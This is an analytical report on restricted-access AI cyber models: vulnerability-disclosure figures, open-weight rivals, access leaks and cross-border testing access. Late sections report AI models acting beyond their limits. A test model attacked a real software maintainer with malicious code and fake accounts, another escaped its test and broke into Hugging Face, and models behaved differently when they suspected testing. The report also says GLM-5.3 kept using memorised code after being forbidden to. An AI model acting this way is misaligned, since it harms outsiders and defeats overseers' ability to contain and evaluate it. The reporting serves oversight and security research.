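Neither Gold Eagle nor the Frontier Model Forum requires a company to report anything, and Gold Eagle doesn't replace the existing channels for reporting a cyberattack in progress. California and New York do require reports from the biggest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a general limit of 72 hours.

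These laws cover far fewer events than their names suggest. California's definition includes deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage) and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fell outside the state laws.

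Even a report that arrives on time may not help defenders directly. California's reports are confidential and go to a state office, which has no duty to warn a hospital that uses the affected software. The 15-day reporting deadline is also long when attackers can write an exploit in minutes. The state laws are more useful for oversight, because they let officials learn about serious failures that a company might prefer to keep quiet. A duty that also covered break-ins like the one at Hugging Face and required a quick, private warning to likely victims would help defenders more.

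## Has early access made software safer?

Early access has helped to remove hundreds of flaws from open-source projects, and probably many more from the products of large companies. It is much less certain that users are safer as a result. The published figures count the flaws that people found, reported and patched, but they don't measure how many attacks this prevented.

### Anthropic's open-source scan

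By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's progress report, the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the two most serious levels. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, began checking the serious ones.

| Stage | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% of all possible flaws |
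| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Found valid | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Not a share of any row above |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of the 530 |

Mythos Preview was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overestimated the severity of 493 of the 1,587 valid flaws. Anthropic estimated that the full set of 6,202 contains nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, which holds only if the flaws people checked first are typical of the rest.

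The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Anthropic had not confirmed. Some maintainers had asked for findings straight away, so Anthropic sent out 1,129 unchecked reports of all severities, and the 530 includes the 175 that the model rated high or critical. Dividing 530 by the 1,094 confirmed flaws gives 48%, but this is not the share of confirmed serious flaws that maintainers had received. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

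Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who do the repairs already had too much work. If the age of the reports were the main reason, most of the early ones should have had patches by the autumn.

### From May to November

Anthropic (2026) updates its figures on a public dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the first version in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can compare the original figures with later ones.

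| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and produced about 98 patches a month. That patch rate is close to the 100 a month in the starting case of the earlier timing formula, but reports arrived more than six times as fast as maintainers produced patches.

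Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May, and all of them were more than 90 days old by the end of August. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch in November. This estimate is rough because Anthropic later removed some duplicates from its totals, but the age of the reports clearly doesn't explain most of the gap.

Some of the 4,458 unpatched reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Other reports describe real bugs that a maintainer considers too minor to fix.

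### What Glasswing's partners found

The partners' totals are far larger. Project Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Hacker News in October. Anthropic's open-source scans had added 5,500 verified flaws by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some of the partners supplied survey data. That estimate could be too high, since those partners may have been the ones with the most to report.

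The partners' figures and the dashboard cover different code. The dashboard covers open-source projects, whose maintainers Anthropic has to contact. A company such as Microsoft or Cisco can find a flaw in its own product and fix it in a routine update without announcing it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that these fixes never appear in Anthropic's records and that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The 129,000 figure counts flaws found, so it doesn't show how many the partners have fixed.

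Mozilla's result is more informative because it counts repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. In an earlier collaboration, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). The newer model's total was about twelve times as large. The two efforts were not a controlled comparison, so some of the increase may have come from a longer search or from Mozilla's growing experience with such tools.

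Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 rated high or critical in severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Companies also seem to be shipping more fixes. By May, a release from Palo Alto Networks had included over five times as many patches as usual, and The Hacker News (2026) noted that Oracle had moved to a monthly cycle for critical security fixes.

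Some of the fastest repairs were made with an unrestricted model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that lets companies scan their own code, customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard by November, after more than five months of regular reports. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. On this evidence, the speed of repair depended more on who owned the code than on which model found the flaw, although Mythos Preview may still have found flaws that Opus 4.7 would have missed.

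### Can outsiders check the claims?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, dated 8 June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that something about the data was "fishy". His main objection was that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have installed a patch would help attackers. To make its claims partly checkable, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from a finding's details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic releases the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the hash. This makes it hard to invent or rewrite a finding afterwards, though it doesn't prove that the flaw was serious. The ledger had 7,349 entries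 in November and leaves out what partners found in their own products, so Schneier's objection still applies to the 129,000.

He also wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. One of his readers replied that nobody could establish his claim without the missing data either. Mythos Preview mostly did better than the models of its time in later independent tests, though several of these measured skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

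### 217 fixes or 629?

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed the project since April. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Anthropic's 37,966 findings with only 217 that the ledger marks as fixed, or about 0.6%. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis, calls this a "staggering failure". Cornelißen observes that VulnCheck's business may explain the sharp tone but doesn't make the figures wrong.

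The figures are accurate, but the comparison is unfair because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 37,966 as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The share of reported flaws that have a patch, 12%, is a better measure, and it is low enough to support much of the criticism.

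The figure of 217 also leaves out most known patches. Anthropic counts 629 flaws as patched, but Cornelißen found that the ledger lists only 217 of them as "fixed". The ledger probably lags because Anthropic hides a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, often weeks after the patch.

The same distinction undermines VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic's findings produced just 15 more fixes between September and November. Garrity's previous analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), noted that the dashboard then listed 421 patched flaws. The patched total therefore rose by 208 while the number marked "fixed" rose by 15, so repairs were slow but had not stalled.

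VulnCheck's complaint about duplicates is partly right. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic uses that label for a finding that matches another of its own, but Garrity takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. Anthropic withdraws an entry if somebody else had already reported the flaw, and it had withdrawn 419 entries for this and other reasons.

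The duplicates still took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already sent them many of these reports. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites an October statement that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. By November, Anthropic counted 3,225, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings. This suggests roughly a third of the unchecked reports were repeats or mistakes.

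There is better evidence elsewhere that other people sometimes find the same flaws before Anthropic does. Garrity's September analysis identified 18 flaws that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck (2026) describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and helped to fix well before Anthropic's report.

VulnCheck is also right to be wary of the 94.2% "true positive rate", which covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total. A finding counts as a success if the bug is real, even if the maintainer already knew about it or doesn't plan to fix it. The rate is a reasonable measure of whether the model finds real bugs, but it overstates how useful the reports are to the people who receive them.

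Severity ratings have a similar problem. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two levels and the maintainers put 51.3% there. A volunteer who relied on Claude's ratings would treat nearly all the flaws as urgent.

Finally, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, which make up about 0.5% of all CVEs published this year. One was in Ghost, a publishing system, and the other in Rejetto HFS, a file server. Garrity concludes that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic implied. He may be right, but the low number is weak evidence for either side. The programme is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them, so its success would produce the same result, and attackers ignore most vulnerabilities regardless of who finds them.

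### Overloaded maintainers

Handling a surge of reports can take up much of a small team's time. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool that many products contain. Over one weekend in October and the days that followed, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. He spent most of that week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them, and ended it with 13 confirmed vulnerabilities.

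These reports came from many people using many tools, so Anthropic is responsible for only part of the load. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, describes AI-assisted reports as typically accurate but much too wordy, and argues that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would betray curl's users. Better reports can create more work than bad ones because maintainers can't safely dismiss them.

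Because of the flood of reports, curl has since 26 October asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of past submissions fell below the high level. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that outsiders can now help to assess reports and write advisories, and calls the change part of a "survival strategy". Attackers can also read the public reports, so curl has given up the head start over them that private reporting normally provides. It accepted this for minor flaws because its maintainers could no longer manage the work in private.

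Serious flaws still get faster treatment. After receiving a report of a high-severity flaw, the curl project brought its next release forward by a few weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would fix that flaw and 21 less serious ones. The project had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021.

### Attempts to speed up repairs

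Much of the money offered, including Anthropic's $35 million fund, pays for computing rather than volunteers' time. Anthropic's partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, comes closer to providing what maintainers lack because it is meant to help them process and sort bug reports.

Anthropic pays six outside firms to review the models' findings, which spares maintainers the false alarms, but the models produce findings faster than the firms can review them. By early October, people had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 findings, or 21%. A month later, the share had fallen to 17%, even though the firms had reviewed several hundred more.

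*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a more selective pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, which cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Cornelißen, who also runs a small AI-based search for flaws, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. His team checks each flaw and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. His projects may have had more time or easier bugs, so the gap between 80% and Anthropic's 12% doesn't prove that checking made the difference, but it suggests that finders who want flaws fixed should care less about the number of reports.

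AI-written patches that maintainers can trust could save more time than better reports. But Heldt and colleagues found that some of the AI-written patches they tested still let another exploit through, and The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written fixes can introduce new risks. Maintainers therefore have to review each patch, which may take nearly as long as writing a small patch themselves.

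Unlike paid checking, OSS Scanner, the free service that Anthropic launched in October, involves no human review. Projects that sign up get the model's reports directly, often with a suggested patch. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human checking had become the bottleneck. Pogorelec's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) notes that these reports have no fixed 90-day deadline, although one may begin if Anthropic later confirms the flaw. Projects can pause the reports or leave.

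The early results vary widely. Penetration testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner, across 48 projects. They judged 85 ready for disclosure, 11 real but duplicates of known issues or other findings, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

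The scanner did much worse on curl. One email on 5 November contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities, of which Claude had rated 44 as low severity and one as medium. VulnCheck cited an interim count in which curl had rejected 19 of 34. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the final count. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

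The two results are compatible because the testers looked only at findings with the highest ratings, while curl received minor findings about code that many people had already searched. The project had also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, and an ordinary bug can still be worth fixing. But the team worked hard for days to confirm five minor flaws. Stenberg accepts that curl asked for the scan, and thinks other people would probably have reported the same problems one at a time.

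Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That advice is sensible, but it means the scanner mostly helps maintainers who are coping. The others would benefit most from another person who knows the code well enough to approve a fix.

### What would count as safer?

Anthropic acknowledges that its count of patches doesn't show how widely people have installed them. This is a serious gap because, as Anthropic's security researchers wrote in June, much of the real-world harm comes from already public flaws that people have patched on only some devices. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Users would be safer if that time fell, whichever model had found the flaws, but a single figure can't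 show whether it is falling.

The most direct evidence would be fewer successful attacks, but neither Anthropic's dashboard nor VulnCheck's analysis measures this. VulnCheck records which of the flaws attackers have exploited, but it doesn't estimate how many they would have exploited without Glasswing. Total attacks are also a poor guide on their own. Criminals are getting better tools at the same time, so attacks could rise even if early access were preventing many of them.

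Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model in April and about 150 more in June. To look for an effect of early access, researchers could compare attacks on the two groups' products during the weeks when only the first group had the model. But the groups differed, because the first included the makers of the world's most widely used software, which attackers target more often. Two months may also be too short for differences to appear.

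Another test would be to run a recent open-weight model, which anyone can now get, on the software as it was before the Glasswing patches and count how many of the same flaws it finds. If it finds a flaw that most users had already patched when the model came out, early access probably denied attackers a chance to exploit it. If few users had patched the flaw by then, the head start was too short or the repair too slow. If the model misses the flaw, fixing it early was less urgent. Anthropic has the records needed to run this test on open-source code, and Mozilla could run it on its 271 Firefox fixes.

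## How well do access limits hold, and for how long?

Open-weight models took about five to seven months to match Claude Mythos Preview. Access limits have kept such a tool for roughly that long from attackers who had no other way to get one. But a small group began using Mythos Preview without permission when it was released, and in July models attacked real targets during authorised testing.

### Rival companies

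On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have "Mythos-class models" within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview in capability from the start, and Epoch AI noted the sceptics' point that its launch had caused no catastrophe. By July, according to NIST, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. The best of them succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, about as often as Mythos Preview had in May.

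The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Defenders therefore keep their lead after a closed rival with good safeguards comes out, until a similar model is released with weak safeguards or with weights that anyone can modify.

### Open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI).

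| Model | Weights released | Cyber ability in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June | 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July | Better than GLM-5.2, but well behind the best closed models |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Around the end of August | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November | Level with Mythos 5, from June |

The estimate for GLM-5.2 comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has only a few ranges. Through most of 2025, the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier had been 6 to 10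 months.

According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, but CAISI judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both findings could be right, because discovering a flaw is only part of an attack.

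Kimi K3 was much weaker at the later stages. On the exploit-building test ExploitBench, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It failed to run code of its choice on the target in all 41 tasks, whereas the best models succeeded in 20 on average. But it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, less than four months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

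Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and delayed the release of its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to company figures reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. The delay seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

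Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Outside evidence suggests this was slightly early. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, which predate Mythos Preview. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun to make similar progress in December 2025. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but its claim concerned one skill, building complete exploits, and GLM-5.3 may be stronger at that than overall.

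The case is clearer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI tested on the same ranges as Mythos 5. On a small corporate network called Doing Life, Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

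So the first close competitors arrived earlier than Anthropic had forecast in June. It is less clear whether "many" companies have such models, since independent results support this only for OpenAI, Moonshot AI and perhaps Z.ai.

Access limits may also slow down competitors who train on a model's answers, since they would learn little about exploits from a public model that refuses to write them. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's poor exploit scores. If such refusals did hold Moonshot AI back, the effect didn't last long. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the October model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training.

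### How much help did the models get?

A public model may find the same flaw as a restricted one because the test made the flaw easier to find. A tester who already knows the flaw can choose which code to show the model. Anthropic's comparison of models on the flaws in Amazon's report had this weakness, because the flaws were already known. AISI's test ranges also help the model by starting it inside the network.

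The amount of help matters because real attackers sometimes get similar help from published patches. Restricting the strongest models should therefore hinder the search for unknown flaws more than it hinders attacks on machines that haven't installed an available update.

A model can also do well on flaw-finding tests by remembering the code. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 by inserting flaws into open-source code and asking the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what the tester changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was always there. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 kept using memorised code after Irregular had forbidden it. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so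 such tests may overstate the abilities of both open and closed models.

Other tests may understate what an attacker could do with a weaker model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation misses the tools and automation that people build around them. The consultancy sells cyber services to the US government, so it has a commercial interest in the threat being taken seriously, but the argument is plausible. Open-weight models are also cheap enough to run many times. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model.

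### Unauthorised access

Access limits also fail if an unauthorized person gets into the restricted model itself. In April a small group gained access to Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and partly by using information from an earlier data theft at Mercor, an AI training company. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later.

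Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reports that Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, describes Project Glasswing as limiting the model to secure environments "with strong access controls" and mentions the incident just afterwards.

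Stricter vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented this, because the weakness was among Anthropic's suppliers. The controls Anthropic now requires of its customers reduce the risk from customers' staff and stolen passwords. A developer has to apply similar controls to its contractors, who may have access before any customer does.

The group could use the model only while the route stayed open, but two weeks is long enough to find serious flaws. A group that meant harm would have had access as early as the defenders did.

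### Authorised tests that reached real targets

Evaluators often need a model with its safeguards off, so a mistake in their set-up can expose outsiders to the abilities that access limits are meant to contain. In its July test, AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

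AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in October. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. When AISI separately asked Mythos 5 about such an attack, the model often called it harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they mentioned more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

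An OpenAI model that had escaped from a test went further that month when it broke into Hugging Face. According to Booz Allen, the model found new vulnerabilities and completed the whole attack on its own. Kelley reports that one of the GPT-5.6 models was involved. No identity check would have helped in either case, because the user was a government institute in the first and the model's own developer in the second.

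AISI paused its riskiest tests. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension addresses incidents like AISI's, where the testers had given the model internet access. It protects less well against incidents like OpenAI's, where the model broke through the barrier, so a test environment for such models also has to withstand an attack by the model inside it.

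Cutting off internet access also makes some tests less realistic, because real attackers use online services and respond to what they find. Evaluators can build copies of those services, but a model may behave differently if it recognises them as copies.

### How long has the lead lasted?

Defenders with early access have had a lead of about five to seven months over attackers who depend on open-weight models. If Fasano and colleagues are right to put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos Preview, the lead was about five months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 fell short, in which case the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview was Kimi K3.1 Pro, after seven months. The gap between Mythos 5 in June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November was about five months.

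The earlier timing formula, with its starting figures, gives 150 exposed flaws after five months and 90 after seven. The actual backlog was much larger. Two days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights, Anthropic's dashboard still listed more than 4,000 reports without a known patch. The June export-control directive had also reduced the time defenders had with Mythos 5.

Open-weight developers would have needed time to catch up even without access limits, so the limits explain at most part of this lead. They did determine who could use the stronger models in the meantime. AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model five to seven months ahead can handle tasks two to three times as long.

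Ordinary criminals may take longer than five to seven months to benefit. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for a normal computer, so they have to rent hardware or use someone else's service, and they still need a way into a network. Many will wait until someone packages the model into an easy tool. Defenders can use open-weight models too. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

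The lead over states is probably shorter, though outsiders can't measure it. A Chinese agency might get a domestic model before its public release, and hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude in 2025. By mid-August 2026, according to Booz Allen, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in another Asian country. State agencies also employ people who can find flaws without a model. Access limits may reduce the number of targets these agencies can attack at once, but are unlikely to stop a determined attack on a single target.

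Open-weight models have not yet caught up with the newest closed models. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, a cyber range that GPT-6 Astra solved, according to AISI. If the usual gap of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match Astra, which dates from September, between January and April 2027. According to Martin, Britain's NCSC also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

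## How are other countries included or left out?

The companies that restrict their strongest cyber models are mostly American, but the software those models examine is used worldwide. A hospital in Lisbon depends on Windows, Linux and OpenSSL as much as a hospital in Ohio does, and the same attackers can reach both. The Lisbon security team's access to such a model depends first on Anthropic or OpenAI, and then on whether the US government objects.

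Exclusion harms a country less when it uses the same software as the United States. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, users in every country can install the fix. The harm is greater when a country relies on programs that are rare elsewhere, because American companies have little reason to search them for flaws. In 2023, for example, North Korean hackers broke into organisations through a zero-day in MagicLine4NX, a login program common in South Korea but rare in other countries. Governments also want to test new models themselves, so that they can warn their own hospitals and power companies before similar tools reach criminals.

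### Britain's early testing

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and the leading American companies have since voluntarily let it test many of their models before release. In May 2026 Microsoft signed a testing agreement with AISI similar to its new one with the US government, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Other countries also gain something from this access, because AISI passes findings to national security partners and to its counterparts abroad, as the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains.

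Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time the institute had missed Anthropic's pre-release testing, and that similar American organisations did get the model. The decision raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

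Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a Politico report of 24 September that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that it wanted to go first "because they're American companies".

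A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Both companies declined to comment. In its launch announcement, Anthropic had said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to add domestic and international partners quickly. Foreign companies therefore also lacked access at first. The June export controls had ended two months earlier, but Anthropic was again restricting access by country, this time without a published order.

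The first reason resembles the general argument for giving defenders access first, but AISI is a tester, and making it wait doesn't help American agencies patch faster. A better argument for delay is that each additional organization holding an unreleased model adds to the risk of theft or accident. AISI's July test, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people, is an obvious example, but the official did not mention it in the remarks Politico published.

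The official also called the rule "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published four days after the Politico story, says that AISI tested OpenAI's model before its public release. Both statements can be true if American testers had Astra first and finished early enough for AISI to test it before the release.

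In that case, the length of the American review matters more than which country tests first. AISI needed only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If American agencies finish a week before a launch, AISI can still do useful work. But if they take until the launch, a rule that the US tests first has the same effect as a ban on British testing.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, describes the change as a softer stance on international AI safety work. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the restored access also covers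 Google DeepMind. DeepMind is based in London but owned by Google, so a rule for "American companies" could have kept British officials from testing a model built partly in Britain.

The best evidence for the reversal is Constantin's report that AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch. It is less clear whether Anthropic has returned to its normal practice. In November, AISI compared the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, from June, rather than with either of Anthropic's two later versions. AISI may have had reasons other than lack of access, such as already having results for Mythos 5.

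Britain did not soften its position in return, at least in public. Butcher reports that Narayan was about to give a speech warning that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. Narayan also planned to tighten the rules on when infrastructure companies must report AI-related breaches, use advanced models to protect government departments, and increase the NCSC's support for businesses. Burnham has promised to seek common safety standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies next year, whereas Trump prefers companies to police themselves. British access still depends on goodwill, so another White House request could interrupt it.

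### The European Union's long wait

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, joined Project Glasswing on 2 June but had to wait for access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic released a week later. The European Commission confirmed only in September that ENISA could use the model, three months after Anthropic had promised it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the French site BDM, reports five months of negotiations, which means that talks began around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

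The export controls on Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so they account directly for only about a fifth of the three-month wait. The rest may be partly due to Anthropic's security requirements for Glasswing members and its talks with American officials, who let US organisations return first.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to evaluate its cyber capabilities and defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). This lets the EU assess the threat itself and advise member states, but organisations within those states, such as a Polish power company or an Italian ministry, would need their own approval to use the model.

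| Model | First approved users | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Testing it by July | About 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not before release | Still waiting on 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Before public release | Testing it by 11 September |

ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5 used up most of its head start over ordinary criminals. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 after about five months, so ENISA's lead lasted about two months. By then Anthropic's American partners had moved on to Mythos 5.1. ENISA was not as far behind with OpenAI, since BDM reports that it was already testing GPT-6 Astra.

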